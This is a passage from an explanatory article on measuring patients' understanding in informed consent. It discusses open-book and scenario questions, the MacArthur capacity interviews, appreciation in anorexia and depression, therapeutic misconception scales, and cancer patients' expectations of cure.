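A false explanation is better evidence of misunderstanding than a low total score. A participant who says that a placebo protects against HIV has misunderstood what a placebo is, whereas one who doesn't mention placebos may have forgotten or been too shy to answer. The interviewers in Tanzania recorded each point only as mentioned or not mentioned, which grouped wrong answers with missing ones. Researchers who use open questions should count right, wrong and missing answers separately, and ask again about anything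 missing before concluding that the participant didn't know it.

### Leaving the document in view

One way to take memory out of the test is to let people keep the document. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it*, did this with the information sheet from a British leukaemia trial. They posted either the original ten-page sheet or a rewritten version to members of the public aged 55 and over, none of whom was deciding whether to join the trial. An interviewer later asked each person 21 questions. For each one, the person had to find the answer in the sheet and then explain it.

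The 55 people with the original sheet each had 21 questions to answer, which made 1,155 attempts in all. They failed to find the answer 109 times, and they found it but failed to show that they understood it only 26 times. So people who have the right passage in front of them can usually say what it means, and much of what looks like poor understanding may be a failure to find or remember the passage. The important exception was the question "What is this trial trying to find out?" Only 24 of the 55 found the answer, and 18 could explain it. With the rewritten sheet, 49 of 61 people could explain the purpose, and the share who got all 21 questions right rose from 15% to 66%.

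Open-book testing of this kind is a weak measure of whether people can apply what they read. One question sounds like a new case because it asks what you should do if you get an infection during the trial, but the sheet gives the answer. A later project using the same method, *Can we achieve better recruitment by providing better information?*, also relied on factual questions about the documents.

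To separate memory from comprehension, researchers need to vary independently whether the person can see the document and whether the question is about a fact stated in it or a case it does not describe.

| | Document put away | Document in view |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in the document | Memory | Finding and reading the passage |
| New case | Memory and comprehension together | Comprehension, with little need for memory |

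Suppose the consent form for an HIV prevention trial states that half of the women will get a pill with no drug in it, and that nobody yet knows whether the drug works. "Does every pill contain the drug?" would be a question about a stated fact. To present a new case, the researcher might say: "Neema has taken her study pill every day for a year. Her new partner has HIV, and she thinks the pill will protect her. Is she right, and why?" To answer well, a woman has to combine the two facts and draw a conclusion that the form does not state.

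A woman who misses Neema's mistake without the form, but sees it once she has the form back, had probably forgotten something. If she can point to both sentences in the form but still believes that the pill will protect Neema, she has not understood what the sentences mean together.

The researchers should use the same answer format in all four conditions, because otherwise shyness or lucky guesses could again produce a difference. They could have everyone choose a conclusion from a list and then give a reason, and score the two parts separately. Someone should read the form aloud to participants who read poorly. The researchers should put the same question to people who have never seen the form. If those people do just as well, common sense is enough to answer it, and a correct answer is no evidence of what the form conveyed.

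An open-book test also resembles the way many people make medical decisions. A patient who takes the information sheet home can look up the number of clinic visits, so she doesn't need to memorize it. She does need to remember some facts, such as which symptoms mean she should go straight to hospital, and a closed-book question is the right test for those.

Tests with new cases take more resources than quizzes. As a compromise, the tool that Mbogua and colleagues describe uses true-false questions for simple ideas and open scenarios for complex ones. Doctors and counsellors from Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda at first had doubts about its cost, the time and skill it required, and the number of volunteers it would screen out. After practising with it, they were more favourable and reported that the scenarios exposed false assumptions about what volunteers knew. They also found that they needed to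 understand the trial much better themselves. In Kenya, Afolabi and colleagues instead turned all their open questions into multiple-choice ones, though they accepted that open questions are in principle the better test. A multiple-choice question can still test comprehension if its options are conclusions about a new case rather than sentences from the consent form, which test only recognition.

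### A test with "understanding" in its name

The study of South African mothers shows how hard it is to build a separate measure of understanding. Minnies and colleagues questioned 192 mothers within an hour of their consent, using nine questions as a "recall" scale and eight statements as an "understanding" scale. The two scales had a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would mean that the mothers ranked identically on both and 0 that the scales were unrelated. A critic of quizzes might cite this as proof that remembering and understanding are largely separate abilities.

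The questions do not support that reading. The "recall" scale measured recognition, because the mothers chose from three answers. One item on the "understanding" scale was about whether the mother would take part again if she had the choice, and about 91% gave the answer scored as correct, "true". A mother who understood everything but didn't want her baby to have another blood test would have lost a mark.

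Other statements on the scale were about motives. A mother got one mark for saying she had enrolled her baby because she wanted doctors to learn more about tuberculosis, and another for denying that she had done it for a free hamper of toiletries. A mother who admitted enrolling her baby for the hamper would therefore have scored lower than one who had the same motive but was too embarrassed to admit it.

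Three statements did cover something like a new case, in which the baby got a bruise from the blood test and the mother had to decide what to do. The correct answers were to speak to the clinic nurse, and not to call the police or go to a private doctor. About a fifth of the mothers said they would go to a private doctor, which may show caution or a low opinion of the clinic more than confusion about the research.

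The low correlation also has a statistical explanation. Short tests are noisy, which weakens the correlation between the two scales. If each scale had a reliability of 0.5, which would not be surprising for eight or nine short questions, an observed correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.74 (0.37 / 0.5). The two scales might then be measuring much the same thing.

Some of the answers are difficult to reconcile. On the first scale, about half of the mothers wrongly said that the study would protect their baby against tuberculosis. On the second, 73% agreed that they had enrolled "even though my baby will receive no extra treatment". At a minimum, just under a quarter of the mothers must have given both answers. Some may have distinguished protection from treatment, while others may have agreed with the second statement because it sounded right.

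Mothers with at least seven years of schooling were far more likely to score high on the "recall" scale, but schooling had no clear link with the "understanding" scale. Minnies and colleagues took this as evidence that people with little schooling can still understand consent. That may be true, but answers about motives and willingness probably would not depend on schooling anyway. Minnies and colleagues acknowledge that their scales overlap and that their questions could not cover everything consent involves.

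### Exact wording and gist

Memory and understanding also overlap, because people remember meanings as well as words. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, holds that people store information in two forms at once. A *verbatim* memory keeps the exact words or numbers, and a *gist* memory keeps their general meaning. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* illustrates the difference with a farmer who has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. The three numbers are verbatim information, and the fact that he has more cows than dogs is gist. Verbatim memories fade quickly, while gist lasts longer, and adults rely on gist more than young children do.

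Two questions can show how this would work in a consent test. Suppose the form says, "Of every 100 people who take this drug, 6 have a serious bleed, compared with 2 of every 100 who do not take it."

- Verbatim question: "How many of every 100 people who take the drug have a serious bleed: 2, 6, 16 or 26?"
- Gist question: "Does taking the drug make a serious bleed more likely, make it less likely or make no difference?"

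One patient may remember the 6 but never compare it with the 2. Another may have forgotten both numbers by the following week but still know that the drug adds a small risk of serious bleeding. The second patient is better able to decide whether to keep taking it, but she would score lower on a quiz of verbatim questions.

The theory therefore supports Meisel and Roth's warning against treating forgetfulness as a lack of understanding. It also implies that verbatim scores should fall faster than gist scores over time. Researchers could test this by asking both kinds of question on the day of consent and again a month later. None of the consent studies described above scored the two separately. Reyna and Hamilton (2001), in *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk*, applied memory research to surgical consent. *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical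 trials on COVID-19* proposes using the theory to write better consent forms.

Gist questions are hard to write. If the form says "this drug makes serious bleeding more likely", the gist question above only tests recognition. Some gists also have no single correct version. *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet* describes gist as the "bottom-line" meaning of information, which varies with a person's values and emotional state. Of two patients who both know that the risk is 6 in 100, one may reasonably call it low and the other frightening. A fair gist question asks about a relation between the facts, such as which of two risks is larger, and leaves patients to judge how serious a risk is.

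Knowing the gist also falls short of full comprehension, which includes applying a fact to a new case. To test that, the researcher would have to ask something like, "A man who takes this drug is about to have two teeth pulled. What should he tell the dentist, and why?" A patient who remembers only the gist has a good chance of answering correctly, unlike one who remembers only the number 6.

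## Appreciation: accepting that the facts apply to oneself

A patient can work out what the man in the dentist question should say and still not believe that the drug could make her bleed. A question about an invented case cannot reveal this, because none of its facts are about her. Psychiatrists sometimes see extreme cases of this. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins, 2023) describes a patient in intensive care who understands what his doctors say about his grave condition but is convinced that he is well and that they are impostors. He might do well on a comprehension test, but his refusal of treatment would not count as informed.

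### The four-abilities model

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed the most influential account of the four abilities that most theorists require for competence:

- *Expressing a choice* is reaching a decision and communicating it.
- *Understanding* is grasping the relevant facts well enough to put them in one's own words, which makes it close to comprehension.
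- *Appreciation* is believing that those facts are true of oneself.
- *Reasoning* is comparing possible outcomes and seeing what they imply for one's own values and concerns.

Appreciation became a separate requirement partly for legal reasons. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) traces it to American court rulings made when patients were fighting for the right to refuse antipsychotic drugs. A patient with schizophrenia might explain accurately what a drug was for but refuse it because he was sure he had no illness, and he would still pass a test of understanding alone.

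There is also some evidence that the abilities fail separately. In 1995 Grisso and Appelbaum interviewed 92 hospital patients with major depression. According to Hindmarch and colleagues, five fell short on understanding, eleven on appreciation and seven on reasoning, and 22 fell short on at least one of the three. The three counts add up to 23, so only one patient fell short on more than one ability.

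A patient can reject the doctor's account without lacking appreciation. A Christian Scientist, for example, may believe that only prayer can heal her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assessor has to distinguish a religious or cultural belief like this from a loss of contact with reality.

Some philosophers want appreciation to include more than belief. Buchanan and Brock, quoted in the same entry, include the ability to imagine what it would be like to live with each possible outcome. This is closer to what most people mean by grasping a consequence, but psychologists have found that most of us are poor at predicting how we will feel. If capacity required this ability, many ordinary adults would lose the right to decide for themselves. The usual tests therefore assess only whether people believe the facts apply to them.

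### A MacArthur interview, step by step

Grisso and Appelbaum's work led to two interviews, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) and a version for clinical research (MacCAT-CR). Before the interview, the interviewer fills in the details of the patient's own treatment or trial. In *because I am something special*, Koelch, Singer and colleagues (2009) describe the parts of the research version roughly as follows.

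1. The interviewer explains one part of the trial at a time: what will happen, that the main purpose is research, how placebos and random allocation affect each person's care, the risks, and the right to leave.
2. After each part, the participant explains it in his own words. If he leaves something out or gets it wrong, the interviewer can explain it again and ask once more.
3. The interviewer asks three appreciation questions. Does the participant believe that the trial's main purpose is not his own care, that he might benefit less than he would elsewhere, and that the staff would really let him leave?
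4. The participant says what he has decided and why, and the interviewer scores his reasoning.

Each answer scores 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if partial or unclear, and 0 if missing or wrong. The invented answers below are for a trial in which half the participants receive a placebo.

| Score | Understanding: "How do the researchers decide who gets the dummy pill?" | Appreciation: "Do you think you might get the dummy pill?" |
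|---|---|---|
| 2 | "By chance. Half of us get it." | "Yes. Nobody is choosing, so I could easily be one of them." |
| 1 | "Some people get it, but I don't know how they decide." | "Maybe, but I expect they'd notice that I need the real one." |
| 0 | "Everybody gets the drug." | "No. They'll give me the real one because my case is serious." |

The same man could give the top answer in the middle column and the bottom one on the right.

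The ranges differ between the two versions.

| | Understanding | Appreciation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCAT-CR | 0–26 | 0–6 | 0–8 |
| MacCAT-T | 0–6 | 0–4 | 0–8 |

Interviewers do not add the scales together. The patient who thought his doctors were impostors might score full marks for understanding and nothing for appreciation, and a total would hide the one result that mattered. The scales also have no official cut-offs. Vollmann and colleagues gave the MacCAT-T to 35 depressed inpatients and found that between one (2.9%) and seven (20%) counted as impaired, depending on the cut-off used. The scores are meant to inform a judgment that the clinician still has to make.

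Koelch and colleagues used the MacCAT-CR with 19 boys aged 7 to 15 who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and whose doctors had invited them to join drug trials. Seventeen of the boys could describe the possible side effects precisely. But 16 thought the trial was meant to find out whether the medicine would help them, a mistake that adults often make too and that researchers call the therapeutic misconception. None of the boys appreciated that he had an even chance of getting a placebo. One 12-year-old had roughly the right idea of the trial, saying he would be "something like a guinea pig", but he misunderstood his own place in it. Asked why the doctors had chosen him, he said he was "something like a special case" because he was so intelligent and had several disorders at once.

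The interviews took 35 to 60 minutes, and all the boys were bored and annoyed by the repeated questions, which may have lowered some scores.

### A scale that penalizes only plainly false beliefs

The California Scale of Appreciation, which the law professor Elyn Saks and colleagues developed for research consent, sets a lower bar. A participant fails an item only if he holds a plainly false belief, such as that the researchers have hidden a transmitter in the pill. He can still pass if he doubts that they are telling him everything or expects to do better than most people in the trial.

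This standard protects people who are merely suspicious or hopeful, but it also misses some important mistakes. Suppose three in ten people who take a drug lose some of their hearing. A musician who feels sure she will be one of the other seven is not deluded, and she may turn out to be right, but she is not taking the risk to herself seriously.

The scale's internal consistency is good, between 0.83 and 0.88. However, the standard version describes an invented study. Unless researchers adapt it to a real one, they are asking people whether they accept that facts apply to them when none of those facts do.

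### How much of the interview is about consequences

Appreciation makes up a small part of both MacArthur interviews. In the MacCAT-CR, it accounts for 6 of the 40 points for understanding, appreciation and reasoning, or 15%. None of its three appreciation questions is about how side effects would affect the participant's life. The MacCAT-T has two appreciation questions, which cover whether the patient accepts that she has the illness and that the treatment might help. The patient whose drug slowly damages her kidneys could get full marks on both without ever having thought about what a year of small losses would add up to.

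An item in the reasoning section comes closer to testing whether a patient grasps consequences. The interviewer asks her to name ways the decision could affect her everyday life. She might say, "I'd have to take a morning off work every month for the blood test, and if my kidneys got bad I couldn't travel to see my son." To answer well, she has to connect facts about the treatment with facts about her own life that aren't on any form. This is the interview's best question for finding out whether she has thought about consequences, but it is worth at most 2 of the 40 points in the research version. It also doesn't cover how effects build up or whether they are reversible, and a patient can name a consequence without considering it when she decides.

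People can also do better at appreciation than at the rest of the interview. Most of the boys in the German trials misunderstood placebos, but Koelch and colleagues found that their reasons for joining or refusing were generally sensible and came from everyday experience. The boys worried about their disorder getting worse, about school and about their relationships with their parents, and they had a better idea of what was at stake for them than of how the trial worked.

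A study of cancer patients shows that a high appreciation score can mean little. Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 56 people at two German hospitals after they had consented to treatment but before it began. On average, they scored 3.33 out of 6 (56%) for understanding, 4.84 out of 8 (61%) for reasoning and 3.46 out of 4 (87%) for appreciation.

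Yet according to the interviewers' notes, many patients were unsure whether their disease was curable, and some assumed that it was. Many did not know what stage it had reached, and hardly any mentioned the option of care that would only relieve their symptoms. They probably still scored well on appreciation because its two questions are easy for someone who has just agreed to treatment. A woman who wrongly believes that chemotherapy will cure her still accepts that she has cancer and that the treatment may help, so she can earn all 4 points without knowing the most important fact about her illness. An appreciation score should therefore be read alongside the understanding score, because a patient can only apply to herself the facts she knows.

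More than half of the patients who completed the mood questionnaire had clinically relevant symptoms of anxiety or depression, but these symptoms had no significant association with MacCAT-T scores. With 56 patients, the study could have missed a modest association. Distress may also affect decisions in a way that the interview does not detect.

### Patients who know they may die

The hardest cases for the four-abilities model come from anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people pursue extreme thinness and may starve themselves to death. In 2006, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and colleagues reported on long interviews and MacCAT-T tests with ten young women who had the disorder. Two clearly lacked appreciation, according to Hawkins, but the group scored about as well as healthy people.

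Most of them nevertheless intended to go on losing weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they said thinness mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work or even life. One participant said, "I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to", and called losing weight "the main thing". A patient who talks like this can accept that she is ill and that food would keep her alive, and so would lose no points on the appreciation questions. She believes she may die and would rather not, but the belief has almost no effect on what she does.

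Tan and her colleagues suggested that such patients may lack capacity because their decisions rest on "pathological values", values that the disorder has produced. On this view, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is different because no illness produced his faith.

Even if an illness produced a value, that does not explain how the value damages the ability to decide. Doctors also define anorexia partly by the desire for extreme thinness, so saying that anorexia causes that desire explains little. And if the value alone were enough to show incapacity, nearly everyone with the diagnosis would lose the right to refuse treatment, although clinicians are supposed to assess each patient individually. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar complaint, that some assessors reason in a circle by presuming incapacity from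 the diagnosis.

Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, doubts that the Jehovah's Witness is so different, because in both cases doctors would be overriding a legally competent adult's long-standing and deeply held commitments about what is worth dying for. Psychiatry's history is another reason for caution. The Prindle Institute describes "drapetomania", a supposed mental illness that some nineteenth-century psychiatrists in the American South attributed to enslaved people who tried to escape, treating the value they placed on freedom as a symptom.

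Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) replied in *Appreciating Anorexia* by appealing to the model's existing appreciation requirement. If a patient does not recognize that her illness is distorting how she sees things, an assessor may be able to find that she lacks appreciation without judging her values.

*Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* describes people who are clear that they don't want to die but may not see their death as imminent, which is a mistaken belief about their own bodies. Asking "Could this kill you this month?" might expose that belief when "Could this kill you?" doesn't, because the patient can truthfully answer yes to the more general question.

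The reply works less well for a patient who accepts even that. Hope and colleagues compare her experience to seeing a stick that looks bent in water, because she may feel fat, know that she is dangerously thin, and still act on the feeling. When a doctor asks her to justify refusing food, the only logical answer left is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and colleagues suspect that she may have formed this preference during the conversation to satisfy the doctor. If so, better scoring will not fix the interview, because its questions help produce the coherent reasoning that scores well.

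English courts have often focused on control instead. According to *Problems of Control*, one judge found that a patient lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". Participants in research by Tan and colleagues likewise reported great difficulty in eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. An interviewer could ask, "If you decided tomorrow that you wanted to eat, could you?" A patient who answers no has described an obstacle to acting on her own decision, without anyone having to judge her values wrong.

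### When the test and the clinicians disagree

A larger study, *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa* (Elzakkers and colleagues, 2018), compared the MacCAT-T with the judgment of experienced psychiatrists in 70 severely ill patients who had had anorexia for an average of 8.6 years. The kappa for agreement between the two methods was 0.23, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

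The totals looked much closer. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that the psychiatrists judged 24 patients to have diminished capacity, while the MacCAT-T put the number at 25. The article uses these totals to argue that many people with severe anorexia can still make their own decisions. That is a fair reading, but the two methods largely identified different people. A rough calculation from the counts and the kappa suggests that only about 12 patients were in both groups, compared with the eight or nine expected by chance.

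The low kappa does not show which method was right. The psychiatrists may have noticed something that the interview misses, such as facts that the patient disregards. They may also have been reacting to the diagnosis or to choices they disliked. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022) surveyed 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States about an invented patient. Between 23% and 35% in each country believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, and these physicians put significantly more emphasis on pathological values than the others did. So at least some clinical judgments of capacity probably depend on what the patient wants as well as on how she thinks. Checking the MacCAT-T against clinicians' judgments would build their views of patients' values into the test.

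### Depression and the view of the future

Depression, a much more common illness, raises the same problem. Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed 17 publications on depression and capacity. The ethicists and clinicians who analysed cases mostly said that appreciation was the ability at risk. Meynen, for example, argues that depressed people cannot appreciate future possibilities. In this account, a healthy person sees many possible futures for herself, and mood affects which ones she can see. A depressed patient might accept that a treatment works for seven people in ten, and that she is as likely as anyone to be one of the seven, but still be unable to imagine herself recovered.

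Test scores show much less impairment of appreciation than case studies do. Twenty-six women with major depression averaged 4.89 out of 6 for appreciation on the MacCAT-CR. In a study of 40 severely depressed inpatients whose doctors had referred them for electroconvulsive therapy, nobody scored below 2 out of 4 on the MacCAT-T's appreciation scale. Yet other physicians judged 21 of 96 patients awaiting the same therapy unable to consent. The comparison is loose because the patients were different and a score does not by itself establish whether someone has capacity. Hindmarch and colleagues nonetheless suspect a measurement problem. Case studies also tend to feature exceptional patients, which may make the impairment look more common than it is.

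The scoring rules help explain why the interview might miss impaired appreciation in depressed patients. The interviewer asks whether the patient thinks the treatment could help her, but scores her explanation rather than her yes or no. She loses points if the explanation rests on a delusion or a serious distortion of reality. Severe depression can also justify a score of 0 if it strongly influences her answer, but the manual gives little guidance on recognizing that influence. Depressed patients often give reasons that sound sensible. "I'm tired, and I've had enough of hospitals" could come from a clear-headed person or from someone who cannot imagine ever feeling better.

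Elliott suggests that severely depressed people may appreciate a risk fully but not care what happens to them. Hindmarch and colleagues think appreciation includes a minimal concern for oneself. If so, an interviewer who scores appreciation is partly scoring what the patient cares about, an issue that also arises in the debate over anorexia.

### Scoring beliefs without scoring values

If test designers ignore whether the facts matter to a person, they will pass some patients who can say that they may die, and believe it, but are unmoved. But giving marks for being moved risks treating unusual values as errors. Many clinicians regard this second mistake as especially dangerous, because doctors used to declare patients incompetent simply for refusing what they recommended.

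Hawkins tries to avoid this problem with an invented patient called Donna, whose case is based on a published one. Donna is an artist in her fifties who has adjusted well to losing a leg to diabetes. She willingly enters hospital to have the other amputated. While she is there, her husband tells her he is leaving her, and after the operation she refuses even routine antibiotics. She passes an assessment of the four abilities, develops an infection and dies. Hawkins thinks it plausible that Donna's grief had given her false beliefs about her future, which no evidence could change while the grief lasted.

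The proposal is to keep the four abilities and add a further check. A patient who has all four would still lack capacity for a particular decision if two conditions both held:

1. There is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own interests.
2. She has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

The assessors would judge a patient's interests by her likely happiness, her involvement with the people and projects she cares about, and her suffering, from her own point of view. Several trained people would have to agree, and if they could not, she would keep the right to decide. A young man two years into anorexia, with a good chance of recovery, would probably lack the capacity to refuse life-saving treatment under this test, while someone with long-standing anorexia and little chance of recovery might well have it. Hawkins does not recommend using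 the test yet because it needs much more development.

Hawkins accepts that either requirement alone would be objectionable but argues that the two together are not. Requiring both would reduce the number of people whom doctors wrongly overrule. But each person they still overruled would lose her say partly because of her choice and partly because of a condition she has, so anyone who rejects both grounds in principle has little reason to accept them together. The proposal is more persuasive to people who think of capacity as a balance between freedom and protection.

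*The ability to value* instead suggests adding valuing as a separate ability. It points out that many patients with anorexia have conflicting values, and may prize thinness while also not wanting to die. An interviewer can at least ask about this conflict, since a patient who has noticed it and can discuss it differs from one who mentions only one side.

An interviewer can also make some progress by separating what a patient expects from what she wants. The interviewer could ask Donna what she thinks her life will be like in two years, remind her that she recovered from depression after the first amputation and still has her friends and her work, and then ask again. If she says, "I'd probably be happy in the end, but I can't face getting there," her forecast is reasonable and her refusal reflects what she values. If she insists that she will never have another good day, whatever anyone mentions,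 her beliefs may be fixed in the way that Hawkins describes. Because most people forecast their feelings badly, the interviewer should not count a wrong forecast against her, but should note whether evidence can change it at all.

Questions like these are better explored in a conversation than with a scoring sheet. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* similarly recommends that people with severe anorexia who are considering experimental brain surgery have a standard interview, such as the MacCAT-CR, followed by a detailed discussion of their motivations, hopes and expectations.

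## False beliefs and hopeful answers in clinical trials

The *therapeutic misconception* is a participant's false belief that the researchers designed the trial around his own treatment. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named it in 1982 after interviewing people in several psychiatric studies. Most of the boys in the German drug trials made this mistake.

In one of those studies, which patients with schizophrenia received a placebo was decided at random. According to Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, some participants failed to appreciate what this meant for them. They understood it in the abstract but could not imagine getting the placebo themselves, because they trusted the investigator to give them the best possible care.

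### Misconception, misestimation and hope

Horng and Grady use three invented patients with advanced colon cancer to separate the therapeutic misconception from two things that resemble it. All three patients want to join a phase I trial, an early study to find the highest dose people can tolerate. The investigator puts the chance of benefit at 5%.

| Patient | What he or she thinks the trial is for | Estimated chance of benefit | Horng and Grady's term |
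|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Finding out how well the drug will shrink his tumour | At least 30% | Therapeutic misconception |
| Susan | Finding the highest safe dose | About 30% | Therapeutic misestimation |
| Thomas | Testing safety | About 5%, and he hopes to be among them | Therapeutic optimism |

Mark gets the odds wrong too, but more basically, he misunderstands what he is joining. His own doctor could change a dose to suit him, while the investigator has to follow the trial's schedule. Susan knows this and is wrong only about the numbers. Horng and Grady think her kind of error is sometimes tolerable, depending on how large it is and how much the outcome matters in the person's life. They would worry, for example, about a cellist who expects a 10% chance of hearing loss when the real figure is 90%. They see no problem with Thomas's hope.

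Other writers define therapeutic misconception differently. Appelbaum, in *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception*, includes inaccurate beliefs about the likelihood of benefit. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, exclude those beliefs and define the misconception as misunderstanding the scientific purpose of research. Susan therefore has the therapeutic misconception under one definition but not the other. Such differences make it hard to compare studies of how common the misconception is.

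The right answer also varies from trial to trial. The MRCT Center's *Therapeutic Misconception Revisited* (2025) summarizes a speaker at a Harvard meeting who pointed out that a participant in a trial comparing two effective treatments may be right to expect a benefit.

### Five statements in Joffe's survey

Five statements in QuIC, the questionnaire that patients answer with "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", deal with the therapeutic misconception in its broad sense. Joffe's team gave them to the cancer patients in its survey and later asked 61 of the clinicians who had obtained patients' consent to answer them as a fully informed patient would.

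| Statement, shortened | Right answer | Patients: right | Patients: unsure | Patients: wrong | Clinicians: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main reason for cancer trials is to improve treatment for future patients | Agree | 75% | 10% | 15% | 46% |
| All the treatments in my trial are standard for my cancer | Disagree | 26% | 27% | 48% | 80% |
| The treatment under study has been proven to be the best for my cancer | Disagree | 30% | 40% | 29% | 82% |
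| My trial has no added risks or discomforts compared with standard treatment | Disagree | 37% | 26% | 38% | 71% |
| I may get no direct medical benefit | Agree | 71% | 12% | 16% | 95% |

The patients averaged 59.4 points on these five statements, compared with 77.8 on the whole questionnaire. Three of the five are negatively worded, and adjusting for this raises the average to 64.1, so wording accounts for less than five points of the roughly 18-point gap. On the three negatively worded statements, the patients averaged about 46, a little less than the 50 they would have scored by marking "unsure" every time.

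Joffe's team reported that 70% of patients did not recognize that the treatment was unproven. This included the 40% who did not know whether researchers had already proved it best and the 29% who believed they had. A clinician would need to have a different conversation with each group.

The clinicians' answers raise doubts about the first statement. Fewer than half agreed that trials are mainly for future patients, although all worked at research hospitals. They may have shared their patients' misconception, as Joffe's team suspected, or they may have had sensible reservations about the wording. Four left the first five questions blank and commented that the answer depended on context.

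Some patients probably interpreted one of the survey's statements differently than the researchers intended. In the randomized trials, 18 of 29 patients in the standard-treatment group agreed that all the treatments were standard, compared with 10 of 29 in the experimental group. Many in the first group were presumably describing their own treatment, which was standard. Allowing for this hardly changed the survey's main results, but the team decided to reword the statement.

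### A scale checked against interviews

Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, developed a questionnaire specifically for the therapeutic misconception. They asked 220 participants in trials at four American medical centres how far they agreed with 28 statements, and kept the ten that worked best. The questionnaire covers beliefs about whether the treatment is tailored to the individual, how likely it is to help, and what the research is for. The researchers also interviewed participants about their trials and found evidence of the misconception in 50.5% of those interviewed.

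The scale agreed only modestly with the interviews. A participant with the misconception would score higher than one without it about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the best cut-off, the scale correctly identified 72% of those with the misconception and 61% of those without it.

In a group of 100 participants like these, about 50 would have the misconception. The scale would flag 36 of them and miss 14, and it would also flag 19 people who did not have the misconception. About a third of its flags would be false alarms. If only a quarter of the group had the misconception, that share would rise to more than 60%. Appelbaum and his colleagues accept that the scale cannot establish whether a particular person has the misconception, and they suggest using it to find people who may need more explanation.

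The scale responds to teaching, which nobody had shown for QuIC. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) asked people to consider invented trials, after explaining to some of them why scientists design trials as they do. Those given the explanation averaged 24.9 on the scale, and the others averaged 30.9. About half of each group was willing to join, which suggests that correcting the misconception need not deter people.

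All the accuracy figures depend on the interviewers having correctly judged who had the misconception. If participants express hopes in an interview and the interviewer codes those hopes as beliefs, a scale that matches the interviews perfectly will misclassify the same participants.

### Patients who expect a cure

False expectations are just as common in ordinary treatment, where there is no research purpose to misunderstand. In *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Weeks, Catalano and colleagues studied 1,193 patients who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. At that stage, chemotherapy can relieve symptoms and add weeks or months of life, but it does not cure the disease.

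Interviewers asked patients how likely the chemotherapy was to cure them. According to Science-Based Medicine's *Expectations versus reality in science based oncology*, patients could pick one of four degrees of likelihood, the lowest two being "a little likely" and "not at all likely", or say they did not know. Dana-Farber's *Advanced cancer patients overoptimistic about chemotherapy's ability to cure, study finds* reports that 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients did not understand that a cure was not at all likely.

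These figures are alarming because patients may accept months of side effects for a cure that will not come. But the question set a strict standard. A woman who chose "a little likely" because she could not bear to rule out a miracle gave an inaccurate answer, as did a woman who expected to recover fully. Because the researchers used a single multiple-choice question, they could not ask either woman what she meant.

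### Answers that express hope

One back-pain patient described the difficulty while helping researchers test a questionnaire on expectations. *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire* quotes the patient asking, "Expect, is that like another word for hope?" and adding, "Because that's how I'm using it."

Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012), in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, measured how much the wording of a question about benefit affects patients' answers. They randomly assigned 171 patients who had just consented to an early-phase cancer trial to one of three wordings. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* gives each wording and the size of each group.

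| What the patient answered | Patients | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| How confident are you that the therapy will control your cancer, from 0% to 100%? | 56 | 64.4 |
| If 100 people took part, how many would have their cancer controlled? | 55 | 43.1 |
| The second question, after answering and discussing the first | 60 | 51.6 |

Changing the question lowered the average by 21 points, although the patients had received no new information. A third of those asked about their confidence answered exactly 50, which may have meant "it could go either way" rather than a one-in-two chance. Higher confidence was weakly linked to a more optimistic personality and stronger spiritual feelings. The answers about 100 people were not linked to either, but patients who knew less about research tended to give higher numbers.

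Hope does not explain the whole error, because even 43 in 100 is far above what earlier trials would suggest. The size of the error is uncertain, since a patient might reasonably count a tumour that stops growing as "controlled". If the true figure were 10 in 100, the average confidence answer would be 54 points too high, and changing the question would remove only 21 of those points.

The third group provides further evidence against a purely expressive reading. Weinfurt and colleagues expected patients who had already expressed their confidence to give a lower answer about 100 people. Their answers were slightly higher instead, though the difference could have been due to chance. The patients may have stayed close to the first number they gave.

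Weinfurt's team had also asked trial participants to explain their answers. According to Duke Health's *Patients' High Expectations of Benefit in Early Stage Clinical Trials*, only 16% said they had relied on what clinicians or the consent process had told them. The most common reason was that expressing a positive attitude would improve their chances. This complicates the idea that such patients are only expressing hope, because they also believe that expressing it helps, which is a factual claim that may be false.

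### The case for mismeasurement

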